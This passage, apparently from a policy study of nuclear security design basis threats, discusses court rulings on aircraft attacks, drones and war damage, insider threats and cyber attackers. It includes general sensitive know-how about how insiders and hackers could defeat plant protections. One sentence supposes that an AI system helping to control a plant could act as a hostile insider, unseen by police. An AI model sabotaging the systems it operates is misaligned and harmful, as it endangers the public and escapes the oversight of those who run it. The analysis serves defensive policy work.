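Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again over the new rule, and New York State joined them. Public Citizen argued that the DBT should not depend on what a private guard force can handle. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the NRC.

The majority accepted the test because the NRC had in effect applied it for years. In every earlier DBT, the attackers were people or vehicles that guards could engage. An airliner used as a weapon is more like a missile, and no crew survives the impact for guards to fight. Once the NRC had excluded aircraft from the DBT for this reason, it did not have to consider shields. The majority also found it "not implausible" that other agencies would prevent most air attacks and that the plants' precautions would limit the harm from the rest. Quoting an earlier decision,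 they distinguished relying on other parts of government to address a risk from ignoring it.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could divide the work between private guards and the state. He dissented over the evidence that this division would keep the public safe. According to several studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, an aircraft could seriously damage some plants. According to one, even a light aircraft striking a control building could lead to a meltdown. The NRC had neither rebutted nor mentioned these studies, and it had not shown the judges its own reassuring studies, even in private. Thomas also asked why barriers were essential against truck bombs but not worth considering against aircraft.

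The dissent is more persuasive on the evidence than the majority opinion, which mostly explains why a court should defer to the agency. A "not implausible" conclusion can still be wrong, and the majority did not claim to have checked the agency's. The judges did narrow the *Siegel* decision, though, writing in a footnote that the NRC could no longer ignore enemy attack and sabotage altogether when judging whether protection was adequate, because it now had its own DBTs and instructions from Congress.

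In February 2009 the NRC announced that designers of new reactors must assess how well their designs would withstand the impact of a large airliner. It still classed such a crash as beyond the design basis and left prevention to the federal government, so a plant's guards would not have to stop the aircraft.

### The spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel

German judges looked more closely at how the authorities had reached their conclusions. The case concerned a spent-fuel store at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant in northern Germany. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection had granted the store a 40-year licence, which a private citizen challenged, partly because of the danger of terrorist attack.

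In January 2007 the higher administrative court in Schleswig ruled that individuals could not sue over terrorist scenarios. Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), a judgment of the Federal Administrative Court, set that ruling aside and sent the case back. According to Becker (2015), the federal judges accepted that the law on terrorist attack also protects individuals, who can therefore sue. The Schleswig court then cancelled the licence on 19 June 2013 (OVG Schleswig, 2013). The radiation protection office and Vattenfall, the plant's operator, asked to appeal, but the federal court refused in January 2015.

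The court ruled that the licensing office had not sufficiently investigated and assessed two dangers, a deliberate aircraft crash and an attack with armour-piercing weapons. It did not find that the store was unsafe, as the state government pointed out in a reply printed by the state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. In 2015 the federal judges found nothing wrong with the court's legal view on the weapons.

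German courts still leave the final assessment of such risks largely to the executive. In the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), a case about a similar store at the Unterweser plant, the court confirmed that its review is limited. It also held that a licensing authority must take account of developments that are foreseeable when it grants the licence, provided that there is enough information for at least a rough assessment. Applied to new weapons, this is a workable version of the IAEA's advice about abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

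The American majority asked whether the NRC's conclusion was believable, while the Schleswig court asked whether the office had done enough work to reach a conclusion. The German question is better for a method that depends on secret judgements, because judges can notice that nobody has studied a particular weapon even if they have not decided how many attackers a plant should have to stop.

The fuel stayed where it was after the licence was cancelled, however. Becker records that the state's nuclear supervisor issued Vattenfall an order on the fuel's continued storage. *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (Pautzke, 2020) covers a February 2020 application to store it for another five years. In November 2020, more than seven years after the judgment, the federal waste-safety office was still screening that application for environmental effects. In Bavaria, the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof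 (2024) had to consider the same dangers: deliberate crashes of airliners as large as the Airbus A380, crashes of armed military aircraft, and armour-piercing weapons.

### Armies and drones

On 4 March 2022 the Russian army shelled and captured the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. A training building caught fire, but no radiation escaped, and the Ukrainian staff kept running the plant under Russian control. No operator's guard force could have held off that army. The attack was beyond any plausible DBT, so responding to it fell to the Ukrainian state, which was fighting for its own survival.

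Fighting continued to endanger the plant long after its capture. In September 2025 it lost all outside power for about a month, and diesel generators had to run the pumps that cooled its six shut-down reactors. Damage to power lines can cause such an outage without any attacker entering the site.

Other attacks came from the air. On 14 February 2025 a drone blew a hole in the steel shelter over the reactor destroyed at Chernobyl in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. In August a drone damaged a transformer at Russia's Kursk nuclear plant, which had to halve the output of one reactor. Russia said that the drone was Ukrainian and that its forces had shot it down. In November unidentified drones flew over the Doel plant in Belgium, which was not at war.

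Bombers and armoured columns fit the old idea of an enemy of the state reasonably well, because only governments have them or can hope to stop them. Small drones are harder to fit into that category, because a criminal or a protester can buy one. The NRC's 2007 argument concerned airliners and anti-aircraft missiles. It does not automatically apply to a drone that fits in the boot of a car, since a private company might be able to install nets or a stronger roof over a transformer.

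The evidence from past attacks has changed too. In 2003 the NRC's analysts advised against including intruders who arrive by air because, according to GAO, they had found little sign of terrorists using such tactics against fixed sites. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

### When the division of labour works

Officials defend the threshold as a way to divide the work between the plant and the state. They acknowledge that stronger attackers exist, which answers the crudest criticism of the DBT, that it rests on a belief that nothing worse could happen. It would also be odd to give power companies missiles and the authority to fire them. But the division protects the public only if the state learns of an attack early enough to arrive with sufficient force before the damage is done.

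Suppose that forty attackers would need 12 minutes from the first alarm to destroy a complete target set, and that the nearest police unit able to defeat them is 50 minutes away. (Both times are invented.) If the police are called at the first alarm, they arrive 38 minutes too late. Either the guards must delay the attackers by 38 minutes, or somebody must alert the police 38 minutes before the first alarm. The plant cannot count on a guard force designed to defeat nine people to delay forty for that long, so the plan depends mainly on warning.

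Yet in 2003 the NRC's commissioners endorsed their staff's working assumption that an attack on a nuclear plant might come with only a general warning. The NRC's mock attacks also did not directly test how outside forces would respond; plant staff only simulated the calls to police. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks resembling the DBT, so it urged close coordination with other authorities. The Department of Homeland Security had begun reviewing security outside the plants' fences and had completed 14 reviews for the 65 sites by December 2005.

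The best argument for expecting a warning is that large attacks are hard to hide. Forty people have to train, travel and buy weapons, and each of them might talk. The state should therefore be more likely to notice a larger group, which is also harder for the guards to defeat. This is a good reason to make the state responsible for dealing with the largest groups.

However, the NRC's analysts had used the same reasoning to limit the DBT itself, as the agency had done before 2001. They told GAO that they had considered including more attackers in the 2003 DBT but rejected the idea partly because a larger cell would be more likely to be detected. The state's surveillance thus helped justify the limit on attackers and was also supposed to deal with any larger group. If surveillance fails, as it did in 2001, a plant could face more attackers than it has prepared for, with no help on the way.

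The argument also works less well for abilities that leave few traces. A few people with drones, for example, need no training camp. An adversary already inside, such as an AI system that helps control the plant, might make no approach that police could observe. The same timing problem bears on the 2026 proposed rule, which would let some plants rely on police instead of their own armed guards.

The state may still have time to respond after attackers wreck the equipment, because fuel takes time to overheat once cooling stops. The NRC found in its aircraft studies that staff would have time to act even in the unlikely event of a release. If police can retake the site before the fuel overheats, and staff have spare pumps and somewhere to connect them, the plant may lose a whole target set without a serious release. But the repair crew cannot reach the pumps while the attackers still hold the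 building.

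## Specifying insiders

Guards and police can share the job of stopping an attack only if the attackers have to travel to the plant. An insider is already there, has a badge that opens the doors, and may finish before anyone knows an attack has begun. Officials who write a DBT therefore have to decide what help outside attackers could get from an insider, and whether an insider might act alone.

In *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the IAEA counts employees, contractors, suppliers, emergency crews and the regulator's inspectors as insiders, along with people whose only access is to computer networks or sensitive information. The definition covers only people, so it excludes software that controls equipment.

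### Kinds of inside help

Besides passive and active insiders, the IAEA recognises unwitting ones, who help an attacker by mistake, for example by clicking a link in a disguised email. It also divides active insiders by whether they would use violence. A non-violent insider works by stealth and may accept that somebody will notice the damage, but will probably stop if the risk of being identified is high. A violent insider is also willing to use force against colleagues, and a non-violent one may become violent as events unfold.

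A non-violent insider is expected to give up when challenged, so ordinary staff can make the challenge, and the IAEA counts the insider as neutralised once identified. A violent insider calls for the same response as an armed intruder. If a DBT rules out violent insiders, the operator can rely on cameras and watchful colleagues in a pump room. Otherwise, it needs guards who can get into the room quickly.

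In the invented country's DBT, the entry for the militia's inside help is "passive, non-violent". The operator must assume that the militia has site drawings and knows when the shifts change, but may assume that nobody inside will let it in. If officials changed "passive" to "active", the operator would have to reconsider every door that an employee can open from the inside, because such a door might not delay the attackers at all.

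The IAEA's model DBT also has rows for the insider's job, such as security guard, maintenance technician or a person who authorises access. It has no separate row for the number of insiders, although the same guide tells states to consider that number in the threat assessment, and it has no column for an insider who acts without outside help. A state that copied the model exactly could leave open how many insiders to plan for and whether to plan for one acting alone.

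### Access, authority and knowledge

According to the IAEA, every insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider:

- **Access** is permission to enter areas, handle equipment or use computer systems, including from a distance.
- **Authority** is the power to carry out operations or to give orders to other staff.
- **Knowledge** is familiarity with the plant, its procedures and its protection, which may extend to knowing how to get around them.

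Any one of access, authority or knowledge can be enough to make an insider a threat. The IAEA gives the example of a manager at headquarters who has little access to the plant but has the authority to issue a false delivery order, which other people then follow in good faith by moving the material.

Outside attackers need numbers and weapons because they have to break through barriers and fight guards. Nine people with explosives trying to reach a pump would set off an alarm at the fence. A technician with the right badge can walk to the same pump during a normal shift and close a valve by hand.

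Insiders can also choose when to act. Suppose a target set consists of two cooling pumps, either of which can keep the fuel safe. An outside group has to destroy both, but an insider who knows the maintenance schedule can wait until one is dismantled for maintenance and then disable the other. The insider could also damage the backup pump in March and the main one in May, so that each looks like an ordinary fault.

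The IAEA warns that an insider's acts may come in an unexpected order, with long pauses while the insider waits to see whether anyone has noticed. It acknowledges that a path or timeline may not apply. This is a problem for designers because they normally judge protection against outsiders by comparing the time attackers need with the time guards need, both measured from the first alarm.

The operator has far more control over an insider's abilities than over an outsider's, because it can decide which rooms a technician may enter but not how much explosive a militia brings. The IAEA recommends dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one person is unlikely to have everything a successful attack requires. A technician might have access to only one of two pump rooms, only during scheduled shifts, and no access to the drawings of the other. Operators can also store spare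 parts away from the installed equipment, so that the same person cannot easily destroy both.

Insiders complicate the rule that officials must ignore existing protection when they judge an attacker's ability. An insider's ability consists largely of the operator's permission to pass through that protection, such as locked doors. A workable solution is for the DBT to specify the insider's job and for the operator to work out from its access lists what a person in that job could do.

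### What the American rule requires

Until 2007, the public text of the US DBT for sabotage described inside help as coming from "a knowledgeable individual" and the internal threat as "an insider, including an employee (in any position)". Only the DBT for theft mentioned a conspiracy between several insiders. Read literally, the sabotage text required a power reactor to prepare for only one insider.

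Congress had told the NRC to consider help from several employees. The agency responded by deleting the word "individual" from the regulation, which now refers to active or passive "inside assistance" and, separately, to "an internal threat", without a number for either. The NRC said this gave it flexibility in defining how many people might be involved. Under the public text, the NRC can therefore require a defense against two or more insiders, but the text does not show whether it does.

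A member of the public asked the NRC to count police officers, firefighters and National Guard soldiers as possible insiders. The NRC refused because these responders do not belong to the operator's workforce, are screened by their own organisations, and cannot enter the protected area unescorted. If an attacker had infiltrated a police unit, the NRC would treat that person as an outside adversary using deception. The IAEA's broader definition seems safer, because guards are likely to let a police officer through the gate during an emergency, regardless of how the officer is classified.

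Operators meet the requirement partly through access authorisation, the process of deciding who may move around the plant without an escort. According to *Modernizing Security Requirements* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), operators currently verify applicants' identity, criminal record and credit history and assess them psychologically. After granting access, they update the criminal record checks, randomly test staff for drugs and alcohol, and obtain a yearly review from each person's supervisor. They also run behavioural observation programmes that train staff to notice and report worrying changes in their colleagues.

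Background checks mainly cover a person's past, and observation can pick up later changes. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as possible motives, any of which can arise years after a person is hired. It therefore recommends repeating the checks, most often and most thoroughly for people with the greatest access. National privacy laws may limit what an employer can ask.

### One insider or two

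Operators can also forbid anyone to work alone in a sensitive area. The IAEA says this two-person rule works only if both people can clearly see each other and the material they are guarding, know the work well enough to recognise a wrong action, and can report it in time. A clerk watching a technician, for example, might not know which valve should stay open.

Suppose the invented reactor has a pump room that nobody may enter alone. If one technician is hostile, the other sees the attempt and raises the alarm. If both are hostile, the rule does nothing, and their visit is recorded as authorised work. A rule that requires *k* people together can defeat at most *k* − 1 colluding insiders. The number of insiders in the DBT therefore determines whether the same room, with the same lock, camera and staff, is adequately protected.

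The two-person rule works reliably only against an insider who will not use force, because a violent insider might overpower an honest partner before the partner could report anything.

Changing the pairs regularly does not reliably keep colluders apart. If forty technicians work in random pairs and two of them are colluding, the chance that those two are paired in any one rota is 1 in 39. Over 100 rotas, the chance that they work together at least once is 1 − (38/39)<sup>100</sup>, or about 93 per cent. The IAEA recommends rotation because people who have worked together for years grow complacent, and it is useful for that. But colluders who are patient, or able to swap shifts, can expect to be paired eventually.

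A plant that must defeat two insiders could require three people in the room instead of two, which increases the staff needed for every task by half. It could also split the target set. If the two pumps are in separate rooms, each with its own team and two-person rule, two colluders from the same team can wreck only one pump, and two from different teams would each have an honest partner. Disabling both pumps without a witness would take four insiders, two on each team. However, each room would have a smaller pool of staff, which makes illness and holidays harder to cover.

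Testing every possible conspiracy is impractical, because a plant with 800 workers has 319,600 possible pairs and more than 85 million groups of three. The IAEA acknowledges this difficulty and suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion instead, such as separation of duties and surveillance.

A reasonable argument for assuming a small number of insiders is that an insider who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported, and the risk grows with each approach. But this applies mainly to insiders who recruit each other. An outside group could approach or threaten two employees separately, and neither would have to trust the other beforehand.

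### Koeberg and Doel 4

In December 1982 four bombs exploded over several hours at Koeberg, a nuclear plant under construction near Cape Town. Nobody was hurt, and no radiation escaped because the reactors did not yet contain fuel. The African National Congress, which was fighting the apartheid government, claimed responsibility. Rodney Wilkinson, who had worked at the plant, later said publicly that he had planted the bombs.

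By Wilkinson's account, he first took plans of the plant and gave them to the ANC. He then went back to work there, smuggled in limpet mines, set them with delayed fuses and left the country. In the IAEA's terms, he began as a passive insider and became an active one. His job gave him access and knowledge that an assault team would have had to gain by force or do without.

The attack and Wilkinson's part in it are well established, but many details of how he got the mines past security depend on his own recollection, and published estimates of the cost and the delay to the plant are less certain. The attack shows that one employee with outside support could place explosives beside some of the most important equipment on the site, though it does not show that four mines would have caused a radioactive release from a working reactor.

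The case at Doel, in Belgium, is more obscure. On 5 August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of the plant's fourth reactor. The turbine overheated and was severely damaged, the reactor shut down automatically, and the unit stayed out of service until December. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped. The operator, Electrabel, concluded that the act was deliberate, and prosecutors opened an investigation.

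Nobody has publicly established who did it, why, or whether more than one person took part. The culprit was most likely an insider, because they reached the right valve and apparently knew what opening it would do. This is an inference from access and knowledge, and it does not show whether the culprit was a disgruntled worker or a terrorist.

Reporters connected the sabotage with Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who had passed a security check to work at Doel and left to fight in Syria in 2012. He left two years before the oil was drained, and no public evidence links him to the sabotage. His case still shows that passing a background check does not guarantee how someone will act later.

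Neither attack fits a DBT that measures danger mainly by the number of attackers and their firepower. Wilkinson needed a few small mines, and whoever damaged the turbine at Doel apparently needed no weapon. However, the Doel culprit did not defeat a target set, and destroying an expensive turbine is much easier than disabling every means of cooling the fuel.

### Why organisations underrate insiders

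The American nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures from many kinds of organisation in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that managers tend to think treachery happens elsewhere. Their examples include the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, whose own bodyguards killed her in 1984. Colleagues come to trust each other and need that trust to do their jobs, so a warning about one of them seems implausible or disloyal.

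Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying too much on background checks or on colleagues to recognise warning signs. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, several people had seen signs of his growing extremism, but the organisations involved did not put them together and act. Rules can fail less visibly when staff who find a procedure slow prop open a door or sign for an absent partner, and managers who care most about output let it pass.

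The 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast shows how coercion can defeat the two-person rule. Opening the vault required two bank officials. The robbers took hostages from both men's families and forced the officials to help them steal about £26 million. Both officials could have passed any background check, and neither had to recruit the other. A DBT that includes only one insider, on the assumption that two employees are unlikely to conspire, would overlook this method.

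Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which protection had failed, so their collection cannot show how often screening and observation succeed. A person who fails a background check and never gets a job at a plant causes no incident to write about. The cases are good evidence that particular safeguards can fail, but they do not establish how many insiders a DBT should include.

The practical objection to going much further is that no plant could run if everyone in it were assumed to be hostile. Staff have to operate the reactor, repair the pumps, guard the doors and watch the cameras, and if they were all conspiring, no two-person rule or permit system would help. Restrictions can also be dangerous. Control-room staff may need to reach a valve quickly in an accident, and a second lock or a missing partner could delay them. The IAEA says that security measures must not compromise safety. It also recommends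 good working conditions and recognition for staff, because constant suspicion could damage the loyalty that makes people report problems.

This is a strong argument against assuming a very large conspiracy, but it does not justify exempting trusted individuals. An operator can assume that any one or two employees might be hostile without assuming that all of them are. The limit on the number of insiders is therefore partly a judgement about what a working plant can tolerate, much as the limit on outside attackers reflects what a private guard force can handle.

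### Access checks in the 2026 proposed rule

The 2026 proposed rule would relax several of the measures that operators use against insiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes these changes, among others:

| Measure | Present requirement | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Check on hiring, then repeat | Check on hiring only |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year only if the supervisor does not see enough of the person to form an opinion |
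| Audits of operators' access programmes | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Random drug and alcohol tests for most of the operator's employees | 50 per cent a year | 25 per cent a year |
| Start of the full access programme at a new plant | Before fuel enters the protected area | Before the first loading of fuel into the reactor |

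The proposal would also move detailed methods of verifying identity from the regulation into guidance. Operators that joined a government monitoring service, such as the FBI's automatic alerts about new arrests, could repeat criminal record checks less often. That change could improve security, because operators would learn of an arrest soon after it happened rather than at the next periodic check, which might be years away.

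The evidence for the other changes varies. The agency cites about 35 years of results to support the lower testing rate. In those results, contractors tested positive two to three times as often as operators' own employees. The rate would stay at 50 per cent for licensed reactor operators, security staff and some supervisors. For everyone else, if the draws are frequent and independent, the chance of going a year without a test would rise from about 61 to 78 per cent. The agency would also allow saliva tests in all circumstances. Staff can collect saliva under direct observation, which makes cheating harder, and attempts to cheat account for 25 to 30 per cent of drug-testing violations each year.

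The case for dropping repeat credit checks is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says they add little, because criminal record updates and behavioural observation find problems more effectively. But debt is not a crime, and an employee can hide it from colleagues. The IAEA lists debts among the pressures that an assessment should look for. The proposal also relies more on observation while reducing the formal reviews and audits that might reveal whether observation is working.

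Some plants could go further and replace psychological assessments and full training in behavioural observation with simple advice to report suspicious behaviour. The operator would first have to show that no attacker could achieve a complete target set, even if guards and control-room staff did nothing to stop the attack. This is sensible if the analysis is right, since an insider who cannot cause a release is much less dangerous, but protection then depends on the operator having found every target set.

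The later start for new plants rests on the argument that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in storage at the plant than it was on the road. The agency gave the Vogtle plant in Georgia an exemption on similar grounds in 2021. Pre-employment screening and access controls would still apply during construction. But an insider may be more interested in the equipment than in the fuel. Wilkinson planted his bombs at Koeberg before the reactors had any fuel, and a saboteur could also leave a hidden fault in a pump that would not be needed for years.

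## Specifying cyber attackers

An outsider who steals a technician's password gains some of an insider's access without recruiting or threatening anyone. Choi (2020) notes in *Assessing Trends in Nuclear Security That Impact the Prevailing Situation* that most cyber-attacks involve privileged access of some kind, often stolen. Outsiders are therefore harder to distinguish from insiders on a network than at a gate.

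The IAEA recommends protecting the computers used for safety, physical protection and nuclear material accounting in line with the threat assessment or the DBT. An operator can follow that advice only if the DBT describes a cyber attacker. The public American DBT describes one only with the phrase "a cyber attack".

### From three words to section 73.54

The NRC added the clause on cyber-attacks at the last stage of the 2007 rulemaking. Its 2005 draft had not mentioned them, though the agency later said that it implied them. Congress had listed cyber threats among its twelve factors, and a member of the public had asked for an independent assessment of every computer system in a plant, with a procedure for detecting attacks quickly and recovering from them. The NRC also cited a national strategy of February 2003, which predicted that cyber threats would become more capable and more frequent.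 It argued that the clause created no new work for operators, because it had already ordered them in 2002 to deal with their cyber weaknesses.

According to a slightly longer explanatory note printed beside the clause, the attackers can exploit weaknesses in the site's computers and communications to change or destroy data and programs, deny access to systems, and stop computers and the equipment they control from working. The note lists only effects. Neither it nor the clause specifies how skilled the attackers are, how long they have prepared or what they know about the plant, whereas the clauses on armed attackers cover training, dedication, weapons and ways of entering the site. The only physical effect stated in the note is that equipment stops. The wording about changing programs implies that equipment could also keep running wrongly, which staff may take longer to notice.

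In 2009 the NRC added a separate regulation, section 73.54, which requires operators to provide reasonable assurance that the computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency preparedness are protected against cyber-attacks "up to and including" the DBT. The public DBT does not specify that upper limit and lists only "a cyber attack".

In *Bounding Cyber in Design Basis Threat*, a doctoral dissertation in computer science, Benjamin (2020) concluded that the plants' licence documents set no limit on attackers' cyber abilities. The restricted documents may contain more detail. But Benjamin, who had worked on nuclear cyber security at Idaho National Laboratory, also found that plants could not measure how well they would withstand any particular attacker's methods. If a plant must resist every possible cyber-attack, nobody can design to that requirement or show that the plant meets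 it.

### Why the usual attributes fit badly

In the invented country, the DBT has a column for nine armed militia members and another for three computer extortionists. The "9" is useful because guards who can defeat nine attackers can normally defeat six, so one number covers every smaller group. Computer skill has no such order, so a plant that can keep out a brilliant group with ten methods of attack may still be vulnerable to a mediocre group that knows an eleventh. The number of extortionists has little bearing on the damage they could do, and the row for weapons does not apply to them.

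Attackers can also copy their tools. The militia's 20 kilograms of explosive can be used only once, but a program keeps working until defenders fix the flaw it depends on. According to Benjamin, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft's software secret for five years. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Within weeks, other attackers had built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom and disrupted hospitals. Criminals also used it in software for stealing from bank accounts. None of these attackers needed the skill to find the flaw or write the tool.

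The same case shows how long a flaw can remain unknown to the people it endangers. An engineer can test a concrete wall and calculate how much explosive it will withstand. Testing software can reveal flaws, but it gives no comparable figure for the ones testers miss. A row in the DBT for "unknown flaws" would be hard to fill in because neither the officials nor the operator could check the number.

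Distance helps protect a plant from the militia, because police may notice the gunmen on the way, but the extortionists can work from another continent. They could also attack several plants on the same night if the plants used the same equipment, while nine gunmen can attack only one plant at a time. A DBT describes an attack on a single plant, so it does not show whether the state could help five plants at once.

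Screening attackers by motive is unreliable too, since some malicious software spreads without anyone choosing its victims. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 servers worldwide and reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a consultant's computer. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but the plant's staff did not know about it. According to Choi, they lost a display of the reactor's safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, although they still had an analogue backup.

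An attacker can also give equipment a valid command at the wrong time, which Benjamin calls mal-operation. The equipment then works as designed. Safety engineers usually estimate how often parts will fail or people will make mistakes, and neither estimate covers a working pump that an attacker has shut down.

### What two attacks required

Choi counts more than 20 cyber incidents at nuclear facilities since 1990, some of them accidental. Only two cyber-attacks, the worm at Davis-Besse and Stuxnet, are known to have seriously disrupted a facility's operations. Stuxnet was malicious software that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Natanz had kept its control systems separate from the internet, and the software probably arrived on a portable drive.

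The people behind Stuxnet exploited several software flaws that the makers did not know about. They also understood the particular controllers at Natanz and how a centrifuge responds to changes in speed, and they kept the control-room displays looking normal while the attack damaged the centrifuges. Developing such an attack takes money, time and probably a way to test it on similar equipment. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

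Yet Choi reports that process experts who studied the attack thought a device to stop any rotor that spun too fast could have protected the plant. The attackers' skill in deceiving people and computers would not have helped them against such a separate mechanism.

In 2017 investigators found malicious software, now called Triton, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the safety system, a set of controllers that work separately from the normal controls and shut machinery down when conditions such as temperature or pressure become dangerous. The attackers had studied one manufacturer's product closely enough to alter its programming. But they made a mistake that caused some of the controllers to shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed exposed the intrusion. The security company FireEye later traced the work to a government research institute in Moscow.

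It is less certain how well Triton's developers understood the plant. Benjamin notes that experts could not say how the software would have affected safety in operation, and that the attack would be hard to repeat elsewhere because each safety system is set up differently. The attack still matters for reactors, which also depend on separate systems to shut them down and cool the fuel. Designers assume those systems will work when the normal controls fail, which would not hold against a single attacker who could disable both.

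The attacks on Natanz and the Saudi plant are weak evidence of how common such attackers are. Stuxnet's developers tried to make the damage look like ordinary faults, and a more careful group might never be detected. The attacks are better evidence of which attributes matter, since both groups would rate high on the IAEA's list for funding, planning and knowledge of the target, and zero for weapons.

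### Levels of knowledge

One proposal for a better description sorts attackers by what they know. Li, Rowland and Hewes, in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, describe three levels, each including the knowledge of the one before ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control):

- **IT attackers** understand ordinary computers and networks.
- **Control-system attackers** also understand the specialised computers that run industrial machinery, and the way these communicate.
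- **Nuclear-process attackers** also have detailed information about the particular plant, such as its normal operating values, control logic, fail-safes and what the control-room staff see on their screens.

Li and colleagues combine the levels with the IAEA's ranking of what can happen to a control system, from no effect to a change that nobody notices. They judge how often each kind of attacker would cause each result if the system had no protection:

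| Attacker | No effect | System fails | Visible misbehaviour | Unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | Often | Most often | Less often | Rarely |
| Control-system | Less often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Nuclear-process | Rarely | Often | Often | Most often |

The model improves on older rankings based on attackers' resources. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had published an eight-level scale, from a few people working for days or weeks to hundreds working for years or decades. Li and colleagues object that ready-made attack software now lets people with little skill or patience achieve what once took a top-level group. Their example is a program that cut off part of Kyiv's electricity in 2016. Its creators could reuse it against other power grids with little change, but to attack another industry they would have to learn how that industry's machinery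 works. Li and colleagues therefore consider knowledge of the physical process the real barrier.

The levels also indicate what defenders need to monitor. Unusual network traffic may reveal an IT attacker, but a nuclear-process attacker can send commands that look normal except for their effect on the plant. Defenders would therefore have to check temperatures, pressures and water levels as well.

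Li and colleagues outline a test scenario for each level but report no trials, and the entries in their table are expert judgements. They also assume that a control-system attacker could do serious harm to an unprotected plant but could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation, because the attacker would not know how to get round its safety features. That assumption is plausible for a single attack but less safe when other things go wrong at the same time. In 2006 excess traffic on a network at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled the controllers of some large pumps, and the reactor shut down. The incident is not believed to have been deliberate, and it involved no knowledge of the reactor. Choi points out that deliberate interference of the same kind could be dangerous if the attackers also prevented the automatic shutdown. In a blended attack, gunmen might cause the damage that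 the hackers did not know how to cause.

The three levels also do not set a limit on the attacker's capabilities. An official could write "control-system attacker" in the DBT, but that would leave open how good the attacker is at that level. The phrase "developing new tools" in the IAEA's model table leaves the same question open. Li and colleagues present the model as a step towards a cyber DBT.

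### A DBT built from known techniques

Benjamin tried to write a cyber DBT. The method starts with information on past cyber-attacks, current intelligence about active groups, and a list of the equipment at a particular plant whose failure would have severe consequences. Analysts look for overlaps, such as a group that has already attacked a type of equipment the plant relies on. They then describe the group using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

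Benjamin's example is an imaginary nuclear plant that uses the same make of safety controller as the Saudi plant. The resulting DBT is a short paragraph describing a government-backed group that wants to damage the safety system and is willing to kill. The group understands industrial control systems and has no help from insiders. The paragraph also lists the group's known ways of getting into networks and the software it has developed, with a catalogue number for each.

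The catalogue also lists countermeasures for many techniques, so an engineer can use the description to find defences. Benjamin arrived at about a dozen countermeasures, compared with hundreds on the nuclear industry's standard list. Three of the dozen were not explicitly on that list. One of those three, which Benjamin considered the most effective of the dozen, was to leave a physical key on the safety controller in the position that blocks changes to its program. Staff could check the key on their regular rounds.

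As the example shows, describing an attacker adds to a general duty to be secure by giving engineers a reason for each defence. It can expose a cheap measure missing from a long checklist. Benjamin also wanted staff to be able to recognise an attack beyond the DBT early enough to call for help, which they cannot do if the DBT has no limit.

But the description covers only techniques that have already been observed and recorded, while the IAEA tells states to consider credible abilities that no adversary has yet shown. A group that found a new way in would fall outside this DBT even if it were less skilled than the group it describes. Benjamin worked out the example on paper and left testing to future research, which is meant to connect software that imitates attackers to a reactor simulator. Until someone does that, it is unclear whether a plant designed to this DBT would resist even the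 group it describes.

### Controls in place of an attacker

Most countries have avoided these difficulties by prescribing security measures, known as controls, instead of describing a cyber attacker. The United States has done much the same in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls section 73.54 performance-based because operators may choose how to comply, but they generally choose between two approved guides, the agency's own and the Nuclear Energy Institute's, and follow a standard list of controls.

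The industry had begun with a voluntary programme in 2005. After the 2009 rule, operators worked through seven interim steps, including identifying their critical digital assets (the computers and devices that matter for safety, security or emergency response), isolating as many of these as possible, and controlling portable drives. They had until the end of 2017 to finish the rest, including an assessment of every critical asset against the list. Because this was so much work, the institute wrote further guidance to reduce the number of controls on less important devices, which the NRC endorsed in 2015. The industry estimated that about 60 per cent of its critical assets could benefit.

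With a list of controls, inspectors can check that a plant has isolated a network or changed a default password, and these measures help whoever the attacker is. Many attacks exploit ordinary carelessness, as Slammer did at Davis-Besse. But Benjamin argues that no research has shown that this approach reduces safety and security incidents, and that even perfect compliance may not stop a persistent and highly skilled group.

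The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposed rule would come with a revised version of the agency's own guide, with about 19 per cent fewer controls. The agency says it wants to concentrate on safety and security rather than general good practice with computers. Operators could also count good practices they already use, even if the guide does not mention them. Plants whose plans follow the institute's guide would not automatically lose any controls.

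Removing controls may be sensible, since Benjamin's example needed only about a dozen, but a percentage does not show how much protection a plant would lose. If each control were linked to something an attacker in the DBT could do, reviewers could ask which attacks would become easier. Without an attacker specified in the DBT, they can judge the cut only by general experience.

The proposal would also let more applicants for new reactors choose between complying with section 73.54 and complying with section 73.110, a newer rule that scales protection to the harm a cyber-attack could cause at that particular design. Section 73.110 suits small reactors that could not release much radiation whatever an attacker did to their computers. It also depends less on a description of the attacker, though someone still has to work out the worst result that the plant's computers could produce.

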